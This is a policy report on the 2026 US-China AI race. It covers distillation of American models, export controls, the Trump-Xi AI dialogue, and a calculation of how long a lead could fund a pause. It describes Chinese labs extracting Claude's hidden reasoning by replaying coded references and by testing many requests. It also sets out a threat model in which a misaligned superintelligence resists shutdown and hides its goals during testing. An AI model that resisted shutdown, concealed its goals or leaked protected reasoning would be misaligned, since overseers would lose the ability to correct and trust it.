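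A company that learns from the leaders should also need to run fewer experiments, and so use a larger share of its research compute for final training runs. Epoch AI found this pattern at MiniMax but not at Zhipu. It had data on only three companies and called the evidence inconclusive.

#### Other ways to copy

Followers also learn from published papers and from researchers they hire, but they still have to apply those methods themselves. Stolen weights are worth much more, and may come from an unreleased model. Distillation gives the follower only examples of the teacher's behaviour, but it doesn't require espionage. CNAS (2026) points out that distillation gets around the security American labs have built to protect their weights. Once one Chinese developer has improved its model this way, others can freely distil from that model.

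### The accusations

In February 2026 OpenAI told the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party that DeepSeek and others were using disguised distillation to "free-ride" on its investments, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic says Chinese AI firms, including DeepSeek, 'distilled' Claude* (2026). Later that month, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Its September report contained much larger numbers:

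| Company | Exchanges reported in February | Exchanges reported in September | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | – |

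Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers that open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards. Anthropic says it identified the companies from IP addresses, shared payment methods and data attached to the requests. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and matched others to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

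The labs worked hard to recover hidden reasoning. Claude returns a coded reference in place of its full reasoning, which it can use to look up the reasoning later in the conversation. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek saved these references, opened new sessions and got Claude to turn them back into text. Another lab tested more than 12,000 requests to find the few that worked.

Moonshot also secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as Kimi's, and kept at least some of the exchanges for training. It forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. One came from a user who Anthropic believes was linked to the Chinese military, and who had uploaded surveillance footage to what appeared to be a Chinese model.

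#### What the US government said

In April, a White House memo repeated the charge of industrial-scale copying, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In July, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable to build Kimi K3 and of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips. If Moonshot did obtain the chips, they may explain some of the progress he attributed to copying.

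On 8 September the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published the US government's most detailed account, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). The agencies named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu). They wrote that these companies had extracted billions of tokens from American models since late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation was the "critical core" of their AI development.

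They inferred this last point from the size and sophistication of the campaigns, which is weak evidence because a company can send millions of requests and still get most of its model's ability elsewhere. Even 10 billion tokens would be less than a thousandth of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to train V3, though a token of expert reasoning is far more useful for training than one from an ordinary web page.

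Some details in the agencies' account are also questionable. The agencies listed GPT-5 and Grok 4 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3, but both came out months after the original R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later versions of the DeepSeek models. Their list for Moonshot includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI gives away.

### How China replied

DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to the February accusations, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In July a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, mocked the claim about Fable by joking that Moonshot must have trained K3 in the 15 days between Fable's release on 1 July and K3's launch, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*. Fable had actually first gone on sale about five weeks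 before K3, which is still very little time to collect data and train on it.

China's commerce ministry called the September notice groundless. It said distillation was a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and complained that Washington was using its security agencies to serve private interests, according to National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026). Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* quotes the ministry's charge of double standards, since American companies have reported distilling Chinese models.

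At least one prominent American lab has trained on a Chinese model's output. Thinking Machines used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early fine-tuning of its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. But Moonshot had released K2.5 for anyone to use, so Thinking Machines did not need false identities or stolen cards. Such fraud is a better reason to object than the training itself, since American labs trained their own models on other people's writing, and Anthropic settled with authors over pirated books. Several experts quoted by Shen also pointed out that copyright does not protect a model's output, which makes "theft" a doubtful legal description.

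Some users of distillation have military ties, which the ministry omits when it describes the practice as ordinary commerce. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use* (2026) found Chinese papers on distilling reasoning and on avoiding detection, many by researchers linked to the military or the arms industry.

### How much of China's progress it explains

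Only the American companies can count the requests, and nobody outside the Chinese companies knows what they did with the answers. The counts measure the effort the Chinese companies made but not how much their models improved. Zhipu, for example, used most of its 3.4 million exchanges to clean up text it had already collected.

Lambert argued in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges with Claude would barely affect its next model, though Moonshot and MiniMax had used Claude more broadly. DeepSeek later made about 80 times as many exchanges in two weeks, so his judgement no longer covers everything the company is accused of. But DeepSeek's technical report on R1 describes R1-Zero, a version that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples. Distillation can't easily explain that result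 unless the underlying V3 model had already been trained on a lot of American models' reasoning.

#### The evidence on Kimi K3

K3 sometimes introduces itself as Claude. Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety group Redwood Research, tested this statistically and found that K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers, according to The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. This is good evidence that K3's training data contained text from Claude, but it doesn't show how much that text contributed. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* found that prompting K3 as Claude did not change its style or behaviour.

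The evidence about Fable is weaker. The three agencies wrote that Moonshot had extracted "significant" Fable data to train K3, and Zvi Mowshowitz thought much of the distillation probably came from Fable. But Lambert thought the timing made any effect on K3 unlikely. Anthropic reported that most of the requests Moonshot forwarded for customers went to Opus models, and Zhipu was the only lab it described as trying to distil Fable.

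Mowshowitz thought distillation contributed to K3's success but was "nothing close to the whole story". He attributed many of K3's gains to its size, and its overall score was roughly on the existing trend for Chinese models. If copying Fable had produced sudden gains, K3 should have scored above that trend, although earlier copying may have contributed to the trend itself.

#### Why K3 was weak at hacking

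The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation could explain K3's poor results on cyber tests. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced hacking requests, so a dataset of Claude's answers would contain plenty of ordinary programming but few attacks. Zhipu's experience supports this idea. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the safeguards, and switched to Opus 4.6 and another American company's model.

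But this remains a hypothesis. Moonshot may have put more effort into coding and office work. CAISI also found DeepSeek V4 Pro far behind on abstract puzzles and on rewriting programs in another language, although American safeguards don't block either task. A general weakness on unfamiliar problems would explain all three results. Anthropic's finding that dangerous abilities can transfer through unrelated text also counts against the hypothesis.

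### What copying does to a lead

The United States has concentrated on controlling the chips used to make AI models, but Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told The Korea Times that it may now have to treat the models' outputs as a form of technology transfer too. Distillation also lets Chinese labs use American compute, because Claude's answers are generated on chips in the data centres that serve Anthropic's customers.

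Suppose, as an extreme case, that Chinese labs could make progress only by copying American models, and needed five months to copy each one after its release. If American labs doubled their pace, Chinese labs would also progress twice as fast and would still be five months behind. The gap in capability would grow, but China would reach any given dangerous capability sooner. Protecting the models would lengthen the lag. If American labs kept their original pace but waited three months before letting outsiders use each model, Chinese labs would be eight months behind.

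Chinese labs do much of their own research, so American companies would gain less from slower releases than if those labs only copied American models. American companies also need revenue from customers to fund their next models. Wildeford warns in *China Is Reverse-Engineering America’s Best AI Models* that Chinese companies that save on development can undercut American ones, which have to recover billions in training costs.

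#### Whether copying keeps a follower behind

A student model can't copy an ability that no teacher model has yet. The White House conceded in its April memo that distilled models do not match the full performance of the originals, though they may look comparable on selected benchmarks. On this view, distillation keeps China close but can't put it ahead, and Chinese progress would slow if American labs stopped releasing better models.

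Lebovic (2026) argues in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was true until early 2026 but no longer always holds, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM-5.1. Copying is only the start of training, and reinforcement learning can then make the student better than its teacher at some tasks. Wildeford adds that a stronger student can help develop its own successors.

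A follower needs its own compute for that extra training, which supports Anthropic's argument that distillation makes chip controls more important. Anthropic also argues that some of the Chinese progress cited as proof that the controls have failed was copied from American work. Both conclusions suit a company that wants tighter controls and competes with the labs it accuses. But the first does not depend on Anthropic's figures, because even a lab with a perfect set of copied answers would need chips to train on them and to serve the resulting model.

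### What could stop it

The easiest remedy is to identify the copiers. Anthropic now requires users of some suspicious accounts to verify their identity, and since April OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have shared information about copying attempts through an industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, according to The Insider. But banning accounts achieves little. When Anthropic shut down nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to others. Identity checks also can't stop a legitimate customer from selling saved conversations. SenseTime bought such transcripts, and MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect them.

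Companies can also make the answers less useful to copiers. Anthropic summarises Claude's reasoning, and with Fable 5.1 it stopped new accounts from editing the earlier parts of a conversation to draw the reasoning out. The three agencies recommend subtly changing the answers that suspected copiers receive. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), companies could also switch suspects to a weaker model without telling them. A customer wrongly suspected of copying would then get worse answers without knowing why. Signs of copying such as round-the-clock use could just as easily come from a business running AI agents overnight.

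Limited release is more effective at preventing distillation. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the public can't use. But fewer customers mean less revenue, and withholding the best models from users abroad works against the goal of having the world run on American AI. Limited release therefore makes most sense for the few models whose abilities would be most dangerous if others copied them.

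Sanctions would penalize companies caught distilling. American officials threatened sanctions in July, and nearly 200 American start-ups urged the US government not to cut off access to Chinese open models, according to Global Times' *China slams US' planned probe, sanctions against Chinese AI firms*. In September China's commerce ministry promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026). People would still have the weights they had already downloaded, and sanctions would require better public evidence than the US government has offered about K3 and Fable.

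None of these measures protects against the theft of weights. Limited release may make theft more attractive, because China could then get the best model only by stealing it. Distillation takes millions of requests, which a company can notice and interrupt, but a thief needs to copy the weights only once. Unreleased models make the American lead larger than it looks, but if *America's Superintelligence Project* was right that Chinese spies had penetrated every leading lab, those models are also the part of the lead that China could take most suddenly. Better security costs money and slows researchers down, but it does not help China the way a faster training schedule does.

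## June to December 2026: Controls on American models, talks with China and new chip laws

In June 2026 the US government began to limit the sale of American models. President Trump issued an executive order that month calling for a "voluntary framework", under which AI companies would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. He said the order did not create a licensing requirement. But on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, and customers regained access on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

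### Who decides what the companies may sell

The Biden administration wrote the first export controls on AI models, and the Trump administration rescinded them in May 2025 because it thought they would stifle innovation. In June 2026, the Trump administration applied export controls to models that Anthropic was already selling. Judging by the dates, one was probably Fable 5, which had gone on sale days earlier.

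Anthropic lost sales during the 19-day withdrawal but probably lost little research time, since a company can usually keep using a model that it can't sell. The withdrawal therefore did more to reduce America's market share, which was David Sacks's measure of winning, than to reduce its lead in capability. Uncertainty about what the government would allow may have mattered more than the 19 days. If scaling01 was right that this uncertainty led American labs to hold back their best models that summer, customers abroad were comparing Chinese models with weaker American ones than the labs could have offered.

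The main argument for leaving the lead with private companies is their results, which the withdrawals don't change, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already built the models. But supporters such as Babin also wanted to win without government control, and after 12 June a company could spend billions on a model without knowing whether officials would let it stay on sale.

This is far from the takeover Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted, because the companies still choose what to train and own the finished models. A control on sales also does little to address his objection to chief executives commanding such powerful systems, since they still command a model before its release.

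Anthropic had proposed around the same time that the government should be able to block models that fail independent safety tests. Under that proposal, a company would know which tests it had to pass. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information on its framework, so outsiders could not check whether officials treated competing companies alike. Officials may have good reasons to keep some details of a dangerous capability secret, but those reasons don't apply to the procedure, which the public needs to know if private firms are to hold the lead under public control.

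### What Trump and Xi agreed

The American and Chinese governments held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026, as part of a round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* reports that Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, led it in New York.

Later that month Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington. He and Trump agreed to discuss the risks and benefits of AI in another round of the dialogue in November, and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). The White House fact sheet, as reported in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), describes the same two steps but calls the technology "super intelligence", or SI. Trump prefers this term because he thinks "artificial" means fake.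 American officials now use "SI race" to mean competition in AI generally, including systems far short of superintelligence.

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel would probably be most useful if an AI system attacked foreign computers without orders, because the victim might otherwise mistake it for a government attack. But someone would first have to admit losing control of the system.

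Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that China wanted to stop American progress because it was behind, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said the United States led by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", which is longer than any of the 2026 measurements of the gap with Chinese models. He also said he did not want to "open it up" to China while America was ahead.

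#### The November follow-up

Bessent had larger hopes for the dialogue. In a speech on 10 November, he said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This could help both countries without either handing over a model.

Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human control of military AI, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. He described the agreement in two ways, saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". The second description is much weaker, because under it a general could approve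 an operation and then let machines choose the targets.

Neither government put the agreement into a written statement after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In November 2024, Biden and Xi had affirmed in writing that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen agreement covers more kinds of force but is harder to hold either government to. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

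Trump's remarks were mixed. He told the summit in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that Trump then announced "joint guardrails" with China, told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted moderate rules for safety, and reminded reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent saw no contradiction between the race and the limits on military AI, which he considered separate matters. He argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American labs to stay at the frontier.

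The second round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still listed it as a November event. As of 5 December, neither government appears to have announced that it took place or reported any result.

Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, told CBS that working-level talks could make relations more durable than personal diplomacy does. Kuo Yu-jen, a political scientist in Taiwan, thought the talks mainly served Xi's aim of "dragging things out", according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

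### How long a pause a lead can pay for

Trump treats slowing down as giving away the lead, while Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei think the United States could use its lead to make time for safety work. How much of the lead it could use this way depends on a fairly simple calculation.

Suppose American models are *L* months ahead. American labs then stop improving them, while Chinese labs continue at the speed at which the Americans covered the same ground. The two countries are level after *L* months. If American labs only slow down, to a fraction *f* of their usual speed, the lead lasts longer:

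time until level = *L*/(1 − *f*)

With a seven-month lead, American labs could work at half speed for 14 months before China caught up. They would make seven months' worth of normal progress in that time, so safety researchers would gain seven extra months. A complete pause would give researchers the same amount of extra time. A gentler slowdown spreads that time over a longer period but doesn't increase it.

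Four months was the average lag of open models in Edwards and Emberson's 2026 analysis. Seven was Epoch AI's average for Chinese models from 2023 to 2025, and 14 was the longest lag it recorded in that period. The table shows what each would allow, in months:

| Lead | Pause until level | Half speed until level | Pause that keeps a 2-month lead | The same, with 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
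| 4 | 4 | 8 | 2 | None |
| 7 | 7 | 14 | 5 | 2.4 |
| 14 | 14 | 28 | 12 | 9.4 |

The last column allows for error in the estimate of the lead. If the error is as likely to go one way as the other, a country that pauses for as long as its best estimate of the lead has an even chance of falling behind. To be 90 percent sure of keeping a margin of *m* months, it can pause for at most

*L* − *m* − 1.28*s*

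where *s* is the standard deviation of the estimate, assuming normally distributed errors. The table uses a standard deviation of two months. That is probably optimistic, because measurements of the lag in 2025 and 2026 ranged from about six weeks to ten months. With a standard deviation of three months, the seven-month lead would pay for a pause of only 1.2 months.

The United States would also find it hard to tell during the pause whether it was losing its lead, because outsiders learn how good Chinese models are mainly when Chinese companies release them. It might discover that it had paused for too long only after it had fallen behind.

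The pause could be longer or shorter under other assumptions. If Chinese labs depend partly on copying American models, they will slow down when new ones stop coming out. If they slow by a quarter, a seven-month lead lasts 9.3 months. But if they learn to automate their own research during the pause and double their speed, the same lead lasts 3.5 months. Unreleased American models may add to the lead, and the theft of a model's weights could erase most of it.

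Trump's estimate of the lead undermines his refusal to slow down. If the United States is a year ahead, it could take the six-month pause that Aschenbrenner thought might be necessary and still be six months ahead. If it is seven months ahead, the pause would leave it with a one-month lead, and if it is only four months ahead, it would end up two months behind. People who believe the lead is small have a stronger case against the United States pausing alone.

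They have less reason to object to slowing down together. If both countries halve their speed, the gap in capability stays the same, but the American lead doubles from seven months to 14 because China takes twice as long to cover the same ground. Both countries also get more time for safety research. The danger is that China might secretly return to full speed. If American labs stayed at half speed, China would catch up in 14 months if it started seven months behind, or in eight months if it started four months behind. A larger lead therefore makes an agreement less risky for the United States, which would have longer to detect cheating. Nothing that Trump and Xi agreed in September or November limits the speed of development or provides for inspections.

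### The triple risk, and the reply to it

In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues published a paper on the triple risk of an AI race. They think the United States should try to prevent a race to superintelligence. They warn that the country could lose the race, that the race could lead to war, and that humanity could lose control of AI whoever wins.

The first risk alone is not a reason to hold back, since a country that doesn't race can also end up behind. The three researchers give some reasons to doubt the second. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks may not stop a rival's programme, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over seemingly harmless computing. But they think a government might still attack if it could see that its rival's AI was rapidly improving itself. Tension over Taiwan would add to the danger.

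They consider the third risk potentially far worse. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Developers can build powerful AI faster if they don't take the trouble to make it safe.
2. A race leaves less time and money for aligning AI with its makers' goals. It also encourages secrecy, which hinders public debate and joint research.
3. Fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage pushes even responsible developers to cut corners. If many groups are trying, the least cautious one may get there first.
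4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals would resist being switched off, since that would prevent it from achieving them. People would probably be unable to stop it.

The fourth step does not require the AI to be conscious or to hate anyone. Training rewards an AI system for what it does, and many different goals can produce the same rewarded behaviour. Developers might therefore discover the system's real goals only once it is in use, especially because current models can often tell when someone is testing them. How likely this is remains disputed. In the 2023 survey of AI experts, 40 percent put the chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043 at 50 percent or higher.

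The best reply is that American restraint doesn't remove the danger if Chinese labs carry on. Zhipu is already working on AI that improves itself. If it or another Chinese lab lost control of a superintelligence, Americans would suffer too, and they would have had no say in how it was built. Aschenbrenner's plan to "cash in" part of the American lead for alignment work also depends on the US having a lead.

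Rendall and colleagues answer that this plan assumes too much. They share Katzke and Futerman's worries about a Chinese attack and a dictatorship in the US. They add that the US government would have to want to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign of that under Trump.

The worries about attack and dictatorship apply mainly to a lead large enough to dominate China, and less to a plan to stay a few months ahead and use part of that time for testing. The doubt about whether the government would give up any of its lead for safety applies to a lead of any size, and Trump's remarks in September support it. Even a 14-month lead would not improve safety if the government insisted on keeping all of it. Companies could use some of the time for testing on their own, but each would fear falling behind its American competitors unless the law slowed them all.

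The two sides are closer on remedies than they seem. Rendall and colleagues doubt that any ban on superintelligence could last, because better methods will eventually let people build it with widely available hardware. They put more hope in alignment research, which one country can do alone and share with everyone. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons, because it didn't want its enemy to lose control of its weapons. Rendall and colleagues want Chinese experts to join existing international forums on AI safety for a similar reason.

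The comparison is imperfect because a method for making AI follow instructions more reliably could also make it more useful to an army, while a lock does not make a bomb more destructive. American labs would have to decide which methods they could safely share. Sharing the safe ones would reduce their lead only slightly, and it would lower both the harm from losing the race and the risk of winning it with an AI nobody controls.

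### The November rule on overseas data centres

The administration tightened the chip controls while Trump and Bessent were preparing to meet Xi. On 16 November the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need a licence to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

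Its purpose was to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they couldn't import. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, explains that a separate bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would authorise the department to regulate renting. In the meantime, the department has restricted the supply of chips to the countries where much of the renting happens. This affects new data centres more than existing ones, because chips already in countries such as Malaysia don't need to be shipped there.

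The new rule somewhat resembles Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, which Trump's officials had rescinded partly because they thought it harmed relations with other countries. The new rule covers five countries instead of most of the world and sets no general caps. But a data-centre company in Singapore again needs the US government's permission to buy chips, unlike a nearby American competitor.

Within three weeks, the latest restrictions had reportedly slowed work on some Chinese models, according to News' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). Alibaba and Tencent told investors that Chinese labs would have to rely more on Chinese chips, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company was training its next Qwen model on chips of its own design. This fits both sides of the argument about chip controls, because the restrictions deprived Chinese labs of compute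 they needed while giving them more reason to improve Chinese chips.

American officials disagreed about how hard to press China. Bessent had complained of delays at the Commerce Department under Howard Lutnick, according to HeadTopics, though he later played down the disagreement. Trump told Fox News that China might get Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better chips had replaced them.

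### Three chip bills in the defence package

Congress wanted to put stricter limits into law, so that a president could not trade them away. It was considering three bills:

| Bill | What it would do | Weakness it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months; give Congress a larger role in reviewing exports | Presidents can loosen the controls |
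| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad | Smuggling |
| MATCH Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking tools for China, and apply American controls to foreign companies | Supplies from the Netherlands and Japan |

The ban on Blackwell chips would make little immediate difference, since Trump had not allowed their sale. The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* compares the proposed system to the one for arms sales, in which Congress can block a licence. The AI Overwatch Act would also limit Chinese companies' use of overseas data centres, and the White House added some of those limits, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*.

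The MATCH Act would change more, because ASML expects to earn about 20 percent of its 2026 revenue in China, and the Chinese factories that make Huawei's processors need ASML's machines and engineers. The Dutch foreign minister said during a visit to Beijing that export controls were for the Netherlands to decide and that Congress should not pass the bill, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*.

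#### Megaspeed and the scandal at Nvidia

In 2024 the Commerce Department began investigating whether Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, had diverted Nvidia chips to China. The Justice Department now leads the investigation. Megaspeed says it obeys the law, and Nvidia says it stopped new shipments to the company in June 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*.

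In November 2026 the New York Times reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive whom American security services suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. China's foreign ministry called the spying allegation groundless. Jensen Huang said he had never believed she was a spy, and Nvidia's board said it had no reason to think company secrets or national security had been compromised. Jensen Huang resigned, then returned 11 days later with Trump's help. On 1 December he conceded under oath, during nearly 12 hours of closed questioning, that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China.

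The affair discredited Nvidia, the most effective opponent of chip controls, though it doesn't prove that the company broke the law or show whether the controls work. In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, had persuaded congressional negotiators to drop the GAIN AI Act. In November 2026 Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, saw a growing consensus for restrictions, and John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, called new limits highly probable. Hakeem Jeffries, the leading House Democrat, promised to work for the three bills.

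The scandal was only one cause. In July, supporters had already moved to put all three measures into the defence bill, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. Senate Democrats then blocked debate on the bill because of its cost and Trump's military actions involving Iran, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. In November the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, which gave Republican leaders a reason to settle the terms before January. The election and the scandal came within days of each other, so their effects are hard to separate.

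Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wanted Congress to vote on each bill separately. Because the chip measures are part of the defence package, members can support or oppose them without a separate vote. The main evidence of the change in Congress is therefore what its leaders agreed to include in the package.

#### Where the bills stood in early December

Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved the inclusion of the three bills on 3 December, shortly before Jensen Huang's public hearing. Maggie Eastland of Bloomberg reported that this was the last approval the bills needed from congressional leaders and that the finished package could appear within days. Negotiators had slightly softened the MATCH Act so that companies such as ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China. An earlier version would have banned the work.

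Both chambers still had to pass the package, and Trump, who had not endorsed the bills, had to sign it. But Congress has passed a defence bill every year for decades. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution expected Trump to accept almost anything in the package because he wants the military spending, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

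On 30 November Nvidia said it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for government audits. If the software works, it weakens the chip industry's main technical objection to the Chip Security Act, which was that location tracking was untested and perhaps impossible. Other companies still worry that compulsory tracking will drive foreign buyers to Chinese suppliers. Jensen Huang repeated in his December testimony that keeping Nvidia out of China protects Huawei, though Beijing was already protecting Huawei by limiting purchases of the H200.

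Building faster at home was less controversial. On 3 December Trump signed a law to speed up federal approval of energy and infrastructure projects, which he presented as a way to compete with China. He complained that China had opened 11 nuclear power plants in four years and the United States only one, according to AP's *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*. The law also requires new data centres either to build their own power supply or to pay for the extra electricity demand they create. Some Democrats objected that it weakened environmental protection.

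### China's export controls on AI

On 16 October China's commerce ministry proposed restricting exports of 23 AI technologies, including some for models, AI agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026). A company would need a licence to install a restricted model on computers abroad, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that it wanted to prevent misuse. According to A News, the proposed controls cover tools trained on sensitive data and capable of hacking.

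Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, so the proposal would not affect a model such as Kimi K3. Future open-source exports would go through a simplified licensing process. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026) adds that until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance.

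If Chinese officials approve nearly every open release, that will be further evidence that Beijing does not treat Chinese models as decisive weapons. If they start to hold back the most capable models, American labs will face less competition abroad from free Chinese software, but anyone outside China will find it harder to tell how large the American lead is.

On 4 December, Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, accused countries that abuse export controls of creating a "technological iron curtain". China's own proposal is narrower than the American controls but is based on a similar claim, that a state may decide where its companies' AI goes.
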